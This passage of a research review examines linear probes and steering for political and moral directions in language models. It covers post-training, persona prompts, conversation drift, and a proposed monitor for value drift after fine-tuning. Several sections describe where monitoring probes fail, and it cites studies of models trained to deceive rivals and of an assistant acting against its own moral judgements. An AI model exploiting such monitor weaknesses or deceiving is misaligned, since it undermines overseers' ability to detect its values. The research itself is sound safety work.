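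With only 500 outcomes and thousands of probe weights, the test is convincing only if it uses outcomes the probe wasn't trained on, and Mazeika and colleagues don't specify this when they describe the probes. The probe could also be detecting how good people generally consider an outcome, rather than the model's own preferences. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had already found that the main difference between a model's activations for high- and low-utility scenarios separates the two kinds. A model needs a concept of what people consider good to understand stories, whatever it would choose itself. Testing the probe on outcomes where the model and most people disagree would help distinguish these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues changed preferences by fine-tuning, without steering along the probe's direction, so they don't show that this direction influences choices.

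Critics can also question whether forced choices reveal stable values. Models sometimes pick option A whichever outcome it contains. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how models express indifference, and that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if a position bias were overriding weak preferences. They have a stronger answer to the objection that wording determines the results, since GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels and phrasings, and long stretches of unrelated code. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead compares graded versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative, which can reveal inconsistencies that rewording the question would miss.

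A model's preferences may be consistent and still not guide its behaviour. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that utilities guide decisions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the preferences did not act as incentives. A probe trained on which options a model says it prefers may therefore not predict how hard the model works to get them.

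The utilities also depend on the persona the model is asked to play. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on models playing politicians, and the utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. Coherent preferences can therefore belong to a perspective the model represents. Without a persona in the prompt, they may belong to the assistant character that the model plays by default. Someone using the probe to monitor a model would need to know whether changing the persona changes the probe's readings along with the model's choices.

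## What post-training does to the political direction

Most of the political directions described so far are in assistants, so it is unclear how much of this structure comes from post-training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that post-training keeps the partisan direction but cuts its link to the output. The assistant writes more balanced text than the base model, but the experiments don't show that the link is gone.

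### The same prompts before and after

Meta made the assistant by repeating three steps: training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), keeping the best of several answers the model generates (rejection sampling), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The scores below are projections of the layer-18 activations onto the direction Tam found with congressional tweets, and positive scores are Republican.

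| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Dictionary features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |

The range of scores shrank from 1.753 to about 0.4 after post-training. The base model completed its highest-scoring prompt, "The Heritage Foundation promotes", in the voice of that conservative think tank, and its lowest-scoring one, "The ACLU fights for", in the voice of the civil liberties group. The post-trained assistant instead described each organisation and listed its positions. On abortion, the base model called access a right, while the assistant set out arguments on both sides. On steak, the two versions gave similar advice and scored almost the same.

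Based on the published figures, the Heritage, ACLU and abortion prompts together account for about 44% of the base model's variance. Without them, its standard deviation would be about 0.18, still well above the assistant's.

The prompt format could explain part of the remaining difference. Tam doesn't state whether the assistant received the prompts in its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Its answers suggest that it did, because they begin a new sentence ("Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform"), whereas in Tam's earlier study the same assistant continued the unfinished one. With a template, the last token before the answer is the same marker for every prompt, rather than the word or punctuation mark where the sentence breaks off. If Tam read the activations at that token, the assistant's activations would tend to be more alike across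 prompts even if post-training hadn't changed the partisan direction. The drop from 706 active features to 244 could have the same cause.

Format has changed the result of at least one other such comparison. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how far models' actions depart from their own moral judgements. In two assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, leaving out the chat template reversed the sign of this gap in scenarios with nothing at stake. The sign did not reverse in Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, which is mildly reassuring for Tam's comparison, although the two measures differ.

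A second problem is that Tam trained the probe on the assistant and then applied it to the base model. The probe can give large weights to parts of the activation that hardly vary in the assistant. Suppose its score is the first entry of an activation plus ten times the second. If the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.005 in the assistant and 0.02 in the base model, the weighted entry has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the assistant and 0.2 in the base model, even if both models represent party equally well. The base model's highest score is 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, so the two models probably don't share a scale.

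Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning, but points out that the model's text matched its scores on prompts such as the Heritage one. A probe trained on the base model's own activations for the same tweets would show how well each version represents party and how similar their directions are.

The evidence from single features is also weaker than it looks. Tam's five policy features were inactive in the assistant on all 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either. One was active on the Heritage prompt, and another on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The autoencoder also keeps only the 64 strongest features, so a policy feature that ranked 65th would appear inactive.

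### Why neutral text can score as Republican

The assistant's average score is 0.169. The average Republican tweet scores 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097, and the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086. By this measure the assistant is further right than a typical Republican member of Congress, yet Tam found its answers balanced on every political prompt.

To explain this, Tam split the score into the parts from which the sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation:

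0.114 (constant) + 0.041 (features) + 0.013 (error) ≈ 0.169

The constant is a vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, whatever the text. It supplies 68% of the score, so most of the score doesn't depend on what the assistant does on a particular prompt. Tam interprets the constant as the average position of the congressional tweets. That can't be right if all the scores are on the same scale, because the average over all tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080.

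The constant, 0.114, is better understood as an arbitrary starting point. Together, the features and the error lower the score to around zero for tweets and raise it to 0.169 for the 84 prompts. Because the constant is the same in both cases, the prompts' higher score must come from the features or the error.

The largely Republican feature for formal, list-like text made the largest contribution on every prompt except the steak prompt. Its average activation of 1.2, multiplied by its alignment of 0.027 with the partisan direction, adds about 0.03 to the score. That is nearly four-fifths of the features' net total, but the total is small only because contributions of 0.232 towards the Republican side and −0.191 towards the Democratic side mostly cancel out. Style therefore explains some of the offset, but perhaps not all of it.

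Post-training teaches assistants to write in this formal, list-like style, so a model that learned to use more numbered lists could move right on Tam's scale without any change in the opinions it expresses. Zero isn't a reliable neutral point either, because it lies roughly midway between the tweets of two groups of politicians, not between left- and right-leaning answers from an assistant.

A projection is more informative when the comparison text has the same format. Researchers could compare the assistant's political answers with its answers about cooking, or with left- and right-leaning answers written in the same style. They could rewrite one answer as a list and as a plain paragraph to measure how much of the score comes from layout. They could also balance the tweets for style before training the probe.

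### Whether post-training cuts the link

Tam's causal claim rests on a steering experiment with 12 prompts. It used two policy features, one for Republican attacks on the Biden administration and one for progressive advocacy, along with three style features and the full partisan direction. The base model described federal diversity programmes as a joke when Tam strengthened the attack feature and as a moral imperative when Tam strengthened the advocacy feature. The assistant described the programmes' aims in both cases. Tam concludes that steering shifted both models' representations, but that the assistant no longer turns this shift into partisan text.

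The first half of that conclusion follows from arithmetic. If u is the partisan direction, h an activation and d the vector added with strength α, the change in score is

u · (h + αd) − u · h = α(u · d)

The activation cancels out, so the shift would be the same in any model, even one trained on no political text. Tam notes that the shift depends only on this product, but still treats the equal shifts as evidence that post-training left the representation intact.

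The second half compares unequal interventions. At the highest strength, the attack feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. Tam's push with the attack feature wasn't short, but most of it did not point along the partisan direction. It had a length of 6, about a sixth of the average activation length of 35 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured one layer later in the same assistant in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*.

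Steering along the full direction is the more relevant test, and Tam's earlier study showed that it could reverse the assistant's stance on Medicare for All. Tam describes this as bypassing the assistant's guardrails, but the reversal means that the direction is still connected to the text the assistant produces. The new experiment included the full direction as a control, but Tam reports only the score shifts, not the resulting text.

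The assistant's text also changed somewhat under the weaker push. With the attack feature, it described diversity programmes as aiming to respect the differences of all employees. With the advocacy feature, it mentioned systemic barriers facing marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing, but it is in the expected direction. Steering did not always have a dramatic effect on the base model, whose text called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" both with the advocacy feature and without any steering. The experiment has one completion for each combination of prompt, feature and strength, so some differences could be chance, and Tam reports no blind ratings of either model's text.

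Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found another feature whose label didn't predict its effect. In Qwen3 1.7B, the feature's strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI, which the model gave in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature far enough removed the disclaimers completely, and at half that strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. They also found three features that could each be suppressed without harming ordinary answers, such as recipes, but suppressing all three left those answers without content. So when steering a single policy feature fails, other features may simply be compensating.

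Post-training doesn't weaken steering in general, either. On the moral questionnaire that Yu and colleagues used, steering moved the Llama 3.1 8B assistant more than its base version. An assistant may have learned to hedge when writing about abortion but not when rating statements. Later layers could also be overriding the steering, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues where steering ended in the word "neutral".

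Tam's results support the narrower conclusion that the assistant takes sides much less often than the base model on these prompts, even though a probe can still read party from its activations very accurately. The assistant also stayed balanced under some steering pushes that made the base model partisan. Post-training may have made the assistant's text less sensitive to the partisan direction, or it may have strengthened a separate tendency to present both sides. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could steer each model along its own full direction, using the same prompt format and pushes scaled to each model's normal variation, then have people rate the text without knowing which model wrote it.

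### When a default lean appears

Post-training affects some value directions differently from others. Reblitz-Richardson notes that moral content becomes readable early in pre-training. In the models that Yu and colleagues studied, post-training then strengthened some moral directions and weakened others, depending on the model family. Legal principles may depend more on post-training. In an informal test on 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, probes on most assistants' activations could predict how much principles such as free expression and due process had driven each ruling. The probes failed on most base models, with Qwen again an exception. But 49 cases are few for a probe with thousands of weights, and the prompts asked how the court should rule, a question that base models haven't learned to answer.

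The same difficulty affects research on the origin of political lean. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction tuning moved models to the left of their base versions in all three open families it tested. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also found a stronger left lean in chat models, but warns that base models often give incoherent answers, which can hide a lean. If a model with a true lean of 0.5 answers at random 60% of the time, its measured lean is 0.2. Training it to answer questions properly would then raise its measured lean even if its true lean stayed the same.

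In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that the lean begins in pre-training. They classified samples of the training data for OLMo 3 7B, an Ai2 model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. They also tested the base model and later versions on 239 policy statements from European voting quizzes, grouped into eight issues. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, but less strongly.

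Across the eight issues, the base model's positions correlated with those in its pre-training data at about 0.9. This correlation doesn't show which data mattered, because the pre-training datasets of different model families correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model should match data it never saw almost as well. Most of the issues are also coded so that a left-wing position means supporting some and opposing others. Any two left-leaning sources would then correlate strongly, even if the strength of their views on each issue was unrelated. Ceron and colleagues caution that the correlations don't establish cause.

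The Llama assistant stayed balanced when it could write freely, so Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to choose. A forced choice can reveal a lean that free text hides, but the format alone doesn't explain why the choices so often fall on the left. A model can therefore write balanced essays and still have a default lean.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training plays a clearer role in a different kind of bias. They described disputes between two countries to the base and chat versions of seven models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted, towards China if their developer was Chinese and away from it if their developer was Western. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the chat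 version favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1.

Only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China, though, and six out of seven is not statistically significant in a simple test of direction. Six of the seven base models put nearly all their probability on one of the two permitted answers, so they were at least answering the question. Bladon and Bent still can't rule out preferences that the question didn't reveal. Their result is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' result, because a model could acquire a left lean from web text and later a preference for its maker's country.

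Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked changes in stance during post-training in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o classify the models' answers to 550 questions about values as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the neutral share and raised the supporting share by 0.15. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. An assistant can therefore become neutral by imitating neutral answers, before any preference training.

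Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in the data tend to take similar positions. Their description of the changes as minimal understates those for climate change, where two of three methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27. When they built pairs of answers with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, PPO, had no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

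The effect of a training stage, then, depends more on which responses are rewarded than on which stage it is. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a similar pattern outside politics. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with DPO, which used rankings of chat answers. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages but did not acquire the preference. Its DPO stage used rankings based on the quality of reasoning instead.

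Whether a political lean survives rewording may hint at where it came from. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked each version of OLMo 3 7B to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and then placed the same choices in everyday scenarios. Strong preferences that survived this change covered 9.8% of the questions in the base model and 12.6% after all of post-training, while those that didn't survive rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of the questions. If political answers behave the same way, a lean that persists across wordings is more likely to come from pre-training. But arbitrary choices are very different from political positions, and nobody has yet run this test on political questions.

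Comparing assistants built from the same base model with different post-training recipes is a more direct way to isolate the effect of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant with Tulu 3, which Ai2 built from the same pre-trained weights. Under pressure, Meta's assistant sometimes chose actions it had judged wrong, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable tendency to do so. Researchers could fit Tam's partisan probe separately to each assistant and to their shared base model. If the three directions were nearly the same but the assistants' default political leans differed, post-training would have changed how the models use political information more than how they represent it.

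## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes

Tam's comparison of a base model with its assistant showed that a probe fitted in one setting can mislead in another. This can also happen within a single model, because a system prompt or an earlier exchange changes the activations for everything that follows. A fixed probe is useful only if the concept keeps the same direction in every context. Kim and colleagues' probes transferred from lawmakers to news outlets, but the prompts had nearly the same form, so the test varied the subject and not the context.

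Suppose a truth probe reads only the first of an activation's two entries, so that its direction is (1, 0). In plain prompts, true statements have the activation (1, 0) and false ones have (−1, 0). A new system prompt could disturb the readings in two ways:

- Rotation: true statements move to (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1). The old probe gives zero for both, but a probe refitted under the new prompt separates them perfectly.
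- Relocation: settled facts stay where they were, but a disputed claim such as "tax cuts pay for themselves" moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The direction hasn't changed, and refitting the probe on settled facts would give the same reading.

After a rotation, the old readings are wrong. After a relocation, they may be a correct measurement of something that has changed.

### Words and axes under a political persona

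The most direct political evidence comes from *Persona Perspectives*, by Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or its conservative Republican counterpart, and used an empty prompt and a "helpful AI assistant" prompt as baselines. Under each prompt, they recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words by asking questions such as what comes to mind on hearing the word. They also built 33 axes separately under each prompt, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposite words.

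A word's position on the liberal–conservative axis had almost no relation to its position on the good–bad axis when the system prompt was empty (r = 0.02), and only a weak one under the assistant prompt (r = 0.21). Words nearer the good end were also nearer the liberal end under the liberal persona (r = 0.75) and nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (r = 0.79).

The angle between the political and evaluative axes changed too. The cosine between the liberal end of the first and the good end of the second was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative persona. These correspond to angles of 67 and 118 degrees, so the two axes must have turned by at least 51 degrees in total between the personas. However, an axis built from words can rotate because a few words have moved. If the persona moves "liberal" and similar words towards good and "conservative"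 and similar words towards bad, the line between the two groups tilts, even if the good–bad direction stays fixed.

The tilt could also explain most of the correlations. If the neutral political axis is (1, 0) and the good–bad axis is (0, 1), tilting the political axis to (1, 0.42) under the liberal persona and (1, −0.53) under the conservative one reproduces the two cosines. If the 9,493 words don't move, their two coordinates are unrelated, and they vary 2.7 times as much in goodness as in politics, the correlations would be 0.75 and −0.82, close to the reported values. So the correlations alone don't show that the model represents ordinary words differently under each persona. Projecting the words onto the neutral axes would show whether they moved. It would also show whether a political probe fitted without a persona still works under one, which the rebuilt axes can't show.

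Other relations between axes also changed in ways that fit research on American politics. The hard end of the soft–hard axis had a cosine of 0.39 with conservative under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one. Hard was also more closely aligned with strong under the conservative persona.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models. To compare them with the language of real partisans, they trained two models with word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. One was trained on 69 million tokens of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and the other on an equal amount of conservative material.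 The differences between the two word2vec models correlated with those in the language models at 0.64 on average.

A one-sentence prompt therefore produces a pattern of associations similar to that in partisan text. But the 528 pairs come from only 33 axes, and several, such as good–bad, wise–foolish and successful–unsuccessful, partly measure approval. The liberal–conservative axis also changed far more than any other, so the correlation may mostly reflect each side's approval of itself. Recomputing it without the liberal–conservative axis would show how much of the match comes from subtler associations, such as those with hardness or individualism.

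### When steering spills over onto other judgements

If two axes aren't perpendicular, steering along one also moves an activation along the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether this affects a model's answers. They built axes for 32 scales on which Americans had rated 360 words, and the words' positions along the axes correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from 0.3 to just over 0.8. They then steered a word's activation along one axis and asked the model to rate the word on another. For example, pushing the activation for "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call a piano soft. The effect on the second rating increased with the cosine similarity between the two axes.

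The change in projection follows from arithmetic, as with Tam's score shifts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will change. Kozlowski and Boutyline added the push only at the tokens of the word being rated, so it could affect the answer only through later processing.

The persona study repeated the test under each system prompt, using 1,000 words and 1,056 ordered pairs of axes. The table shows how well cosines measured under one prompt predicted spillovers measured under a persona.

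| Cosines taken from | Spillovers under the liberal persona | Spillovers under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own geometry predicted spillover best, but even the opposite persona's geometry predicted it fairly well. Much of the structure therefore doesn't depend on the persona. Differences in cosine between the personas predicted differences in spillover at 0.69.

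This test is less strict than the earlier one, because Kozlowski and colleagues steered at the last token of the prompt, which directly produces the answer. Steering there can make the word "good" more likely without changing how the model represents the thing it is rating. If each persona was steered with its own version of an axis, the spillovers may also differ only because the vectors did. Adding the same vector under both personas would rule this out.

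The result still matters for correcting a political lean by steering, because the same correction could shift a model's judgements of strength or morality one way when it speaks as a liberal and another way when it speaks as a conservative.

### Truth and morality probes under a persona

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested fixed probes like those a developer might use for monitoring. They trained one set on uncontroversial true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles, and another on acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as honestly calling in sick or lying about being sick. They kept 1,840 of the 9,192 statements and 400 of the 8,000 actions for testing. All training used an empty system prompt. They compared ordinary linear probes with classifiers built from eight sparse autoencoder features and from hand-picked word vectors such as "accurate" and "mistaken".

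When the model had no persona, the classifiers were 94 to 99% accurate on new uncontroversial statements and about 99% accurate on new actions. They stayed accurate under both personas, except that the sparse autoencoder's truth classifier fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

Their readings of contested statements changed much more. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three classifiers. For actions that conservatives usually defend, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across the classifiers from 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97% under the conservative one.

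Together, these results suggest that the model's representations of the disputed claims moved, rather than the truth direction itself rotating. A large rotation should also have made the probes misclassify ordinary facts, but they still separated true statements from false ones while the disputed claims crossed the boundary. The direction may still have rotated by a smaller amount, since a misaligned probe can classify true and false statements correctly if they are far enough apart.

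The probes rated many conservative factual claims as untrue even under the conservative persona, so they didn't simply follow the persona's politics either. Their ratings matched the model's own answers, since it rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. With no persona, both the probes and the model's answers favoured liberal positions, so a reading taken with an empty prompt reflects the default assistant's leaning and isn't a neutral baseline.

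### A failed probe or a correct reading of the speaker

Whether these probes failed depends on what they are supposed to measure. A monitor meant to detect false claims about elections has failed if its reading depends on who the model is pretending to be, but a probe meant to track what the simulated speaker believes should change with the speaker. The training data doesn't show which of these the probes learned. Liberals, conservatives and the default assistant all agree that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, so "true" and "true according to the speaker" have the same labels in that data.

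Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this ambiguity in a game where a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a truth probe fitted on those trials might have learned either. The probe had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials in a Gemma 2 9B model trained to play the game, which means its rankings were almost completely reversed. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations. The model had therefore kept the truth in a linearly readable form, and the low score came from the choice of training examples. The result is clear partly because the game is simple. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples.

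The same remedy would work less well for moral questions. A researcher can label a claim about election fraud as false regardless of who is speaking, but people disagree about whether owning a gun is acceptable. To build a probe for morality, the researcher therefore has to choose someone's viewpoint as the standard.

Some personas change a truth reading less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and types. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an invisible ether carries light, with falsehoods on the same subjects that the character would have rejected. When given the role in a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, the believed falsehoods scored as somewhat less false than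 the others, but they still scored as false.

The difference from the political results could come from where each group read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, where the model is already computing what the persona will say. In their word study, averaging over the whole prompt instead of using only its last token roughly halved the differences between personas. The choice of statements could also matter, since the training data probably contains far more text that treats the ether as a mistake than text that settles a current political dispute. Reading the political statements at both positions would distinguish between these explanations.

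### Readings that flip during a conversation

A persona can also develop without a system prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations for correct and incorrect yes-or-no answers to general questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. An ethics probe's scores also reversed.

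The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data and still labeled answers by whether they were factually true. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model praised the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The new probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed the two on questions about the topic of conversation.

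The model's own answers had also changed. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%, but on questions about chakras it fell from 78% to zero. This looks like relocation again, but only on subjects where the speaker's position had changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung depending on whose turn it was. A science fiction story about a conscious model caused much less change, so reading the content isn't enough to produce the larger swings. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing.

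The effect of steering can change too. In a separate experiment, steering Gemma along a direction for answering "yes" worked as expected at the start, but after the chakra conversation the same steering made the model answer "no" more often. This reversal did not occur in the consciousness conversation. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change, the 12-billion version showed more, and the 27-billion version showed the most, so testing only small models could understate the problem.

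A comparable case for a political monitor is a long conversation with a committed partisan. If the model gradually adopts the user's views, a fixed probe might classify those views as ordinary facts or acceptable conduct.

### How strong the evidence for rotation is

Truth readings should respond to some kinds of context, such as premises that support or contradict a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, applied fixed probes to statements that followed a relevant premise. One probe on Llama-2-7B gave statements an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting ones. But unrelated premises also moved the readings, by about 0.9 times as much as the relevant ones.

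Training the probe on examples with premises reduced this ratio to 0.58, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because the relevant premises also came to have a larger effect. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that unrelated premises still moved the probability by about 0.24, the same as before.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, provide the clearest evidence that a direction can rotate when the context changes. They fitted truth probes to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on plain statements, then on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, while probes fitted under differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other. Asking the model to judge a statement seems to put it in a different state than just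 showing it the statement.

However, the old probes for simple facts failed sharply only in particular layers. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still give similar readings if they differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use a version of cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probe directions v and w and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

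vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that a fixed probe will fail.

Refitting a probe in each context can even suggest that a direction has rotated when a fixed probe still works. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Truth probes refitted on each variant's ally trials found different directions, and their AUCs on the rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under another instruction had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials of all 14 variants.

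*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without supporting text. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, but never reached zero. Because each vector is the difference between only two activations, incidental wording would keep the angle above zero even if the underlying direction were fixed. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training, which is better evidence that the direction changes with context.

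Changing a model's weights can produce a clearer rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth probes from before and after training. The average cosine similarity was 0.40 for an intensive form of character training and 0.82 for simpler training on in-character answers. A drift monitor would have to account for changes in the weights as well as in the prompt.

### Training a probe across many contexts

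These probes may have failed because researchers trained them in too few contexts. The best evidence for this comes from Ying and colleagues, who worked with Llama 3.3 70B. Their datasets covered several kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics, along with lies told to please a user and statements made when the model was instructed to be dishonest. Probes trained on a single kind of truth did little better than guessing on those last two sets, with AUCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe.

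So one direction can work across all these contexts, even if training on any one of them fails to find it. But the joint probe was trained on other examples from every context in which it was tested, and a monitor needs to work in contexts that nobody anticipated. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data, but this did not make their probe reliable in the later conversations. They added only that one context, and a wider range might have done better.

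Other results on transfer are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task often failed on another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes trained on plain facts in cases where the prompt contains the relevant knowledge, and Adarsh and colleagues report that these probes did transfer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) first finds the main directions along which activations vary between harmful and harmless personas, then trains probes for deception and sycophancy only on those directions. These probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

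A direction that stays readable across contexts may still be poor for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along their general truth direction, its answers became slightly worse, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

Nobody has yet trained political probes on data that vary the politics of the text and the politics of the model's persona independently. Such data could come from showing the model the same liberal and conservative articles under liberal, conservative and neutral system prompts. One probe could learn to predict the politics of the article and another the politics of the persona. Testing both on a persona left out of training, such as a libertarian or a European social democrat, would show whether they can still distinguish the article's politics from the persona's.

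## Detecting value drift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one job can change values that the training examples never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose. The model's answers also moved right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original. A company that tested only economics and general ability would have missed the shift on other topics.

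A probe for a political direction might detect value drift without a long list of questions on every topic. But a system prompt or an earlier exchange can also change the probe's reading. Readings before and after fine-tuning therefore have to use the same context, so that only the model's weights differ.

### The steps of a monitor

A simple monitor has five steps:

1. Before training, choose a set of prompts, a layer and a direction.
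2. Run the original model on the prompts and record each activation's projection onto the direction.
3. After training, run the new model on the same prompts in the same format and record the projections again.
4. Subtract the old projection from the new one for each prompt. Test whether the average difference is larger than chance, and larger than harmless training would produce.
5. If it is, have both models answer political questions, and have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

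Researchers can read the activations at the last token of the prompt or average them over the model's answer. At the last prompt token, the original and fine-tuned models have processed the same text, so any difference comes from the weights. An average over the answer captures more of the answer's content, but it also changes when answers become longer or switch to bullet points.

If fine-tuning changed only the layers after 18, the layer-18 projection at the prompt would stay exactly the same whatever the model went on to write, because the activation there depends only on the layers up to 18. This could matter for politics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared left- and right-tuned versions of four models and found that most of the neurons that differed strongly between them were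 in the topmost layers. The change may still start earlier, since a difference in one layer carries forward to the next. Reading one late layer as well as a middle one would reduce the risk of missing a change.

### How small a shift the monitor can detect

Tam's figures for the Llama 3.1 8B assistant allow a rough calculation. The scores of the 84 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.07, and the average Republican and Democratic tweets were 0.166 apart on the same scale. If we treat the scores before and after training as two separate samples with the same spread, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

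√(0.07²/84 + 0.07²/84) ≈ 0.011

A true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected in 80% of cases at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is 0.03, or 18% of the gap between the parties. The smallest detectable shift shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a shift of 0.01 would take about 770 prompts.

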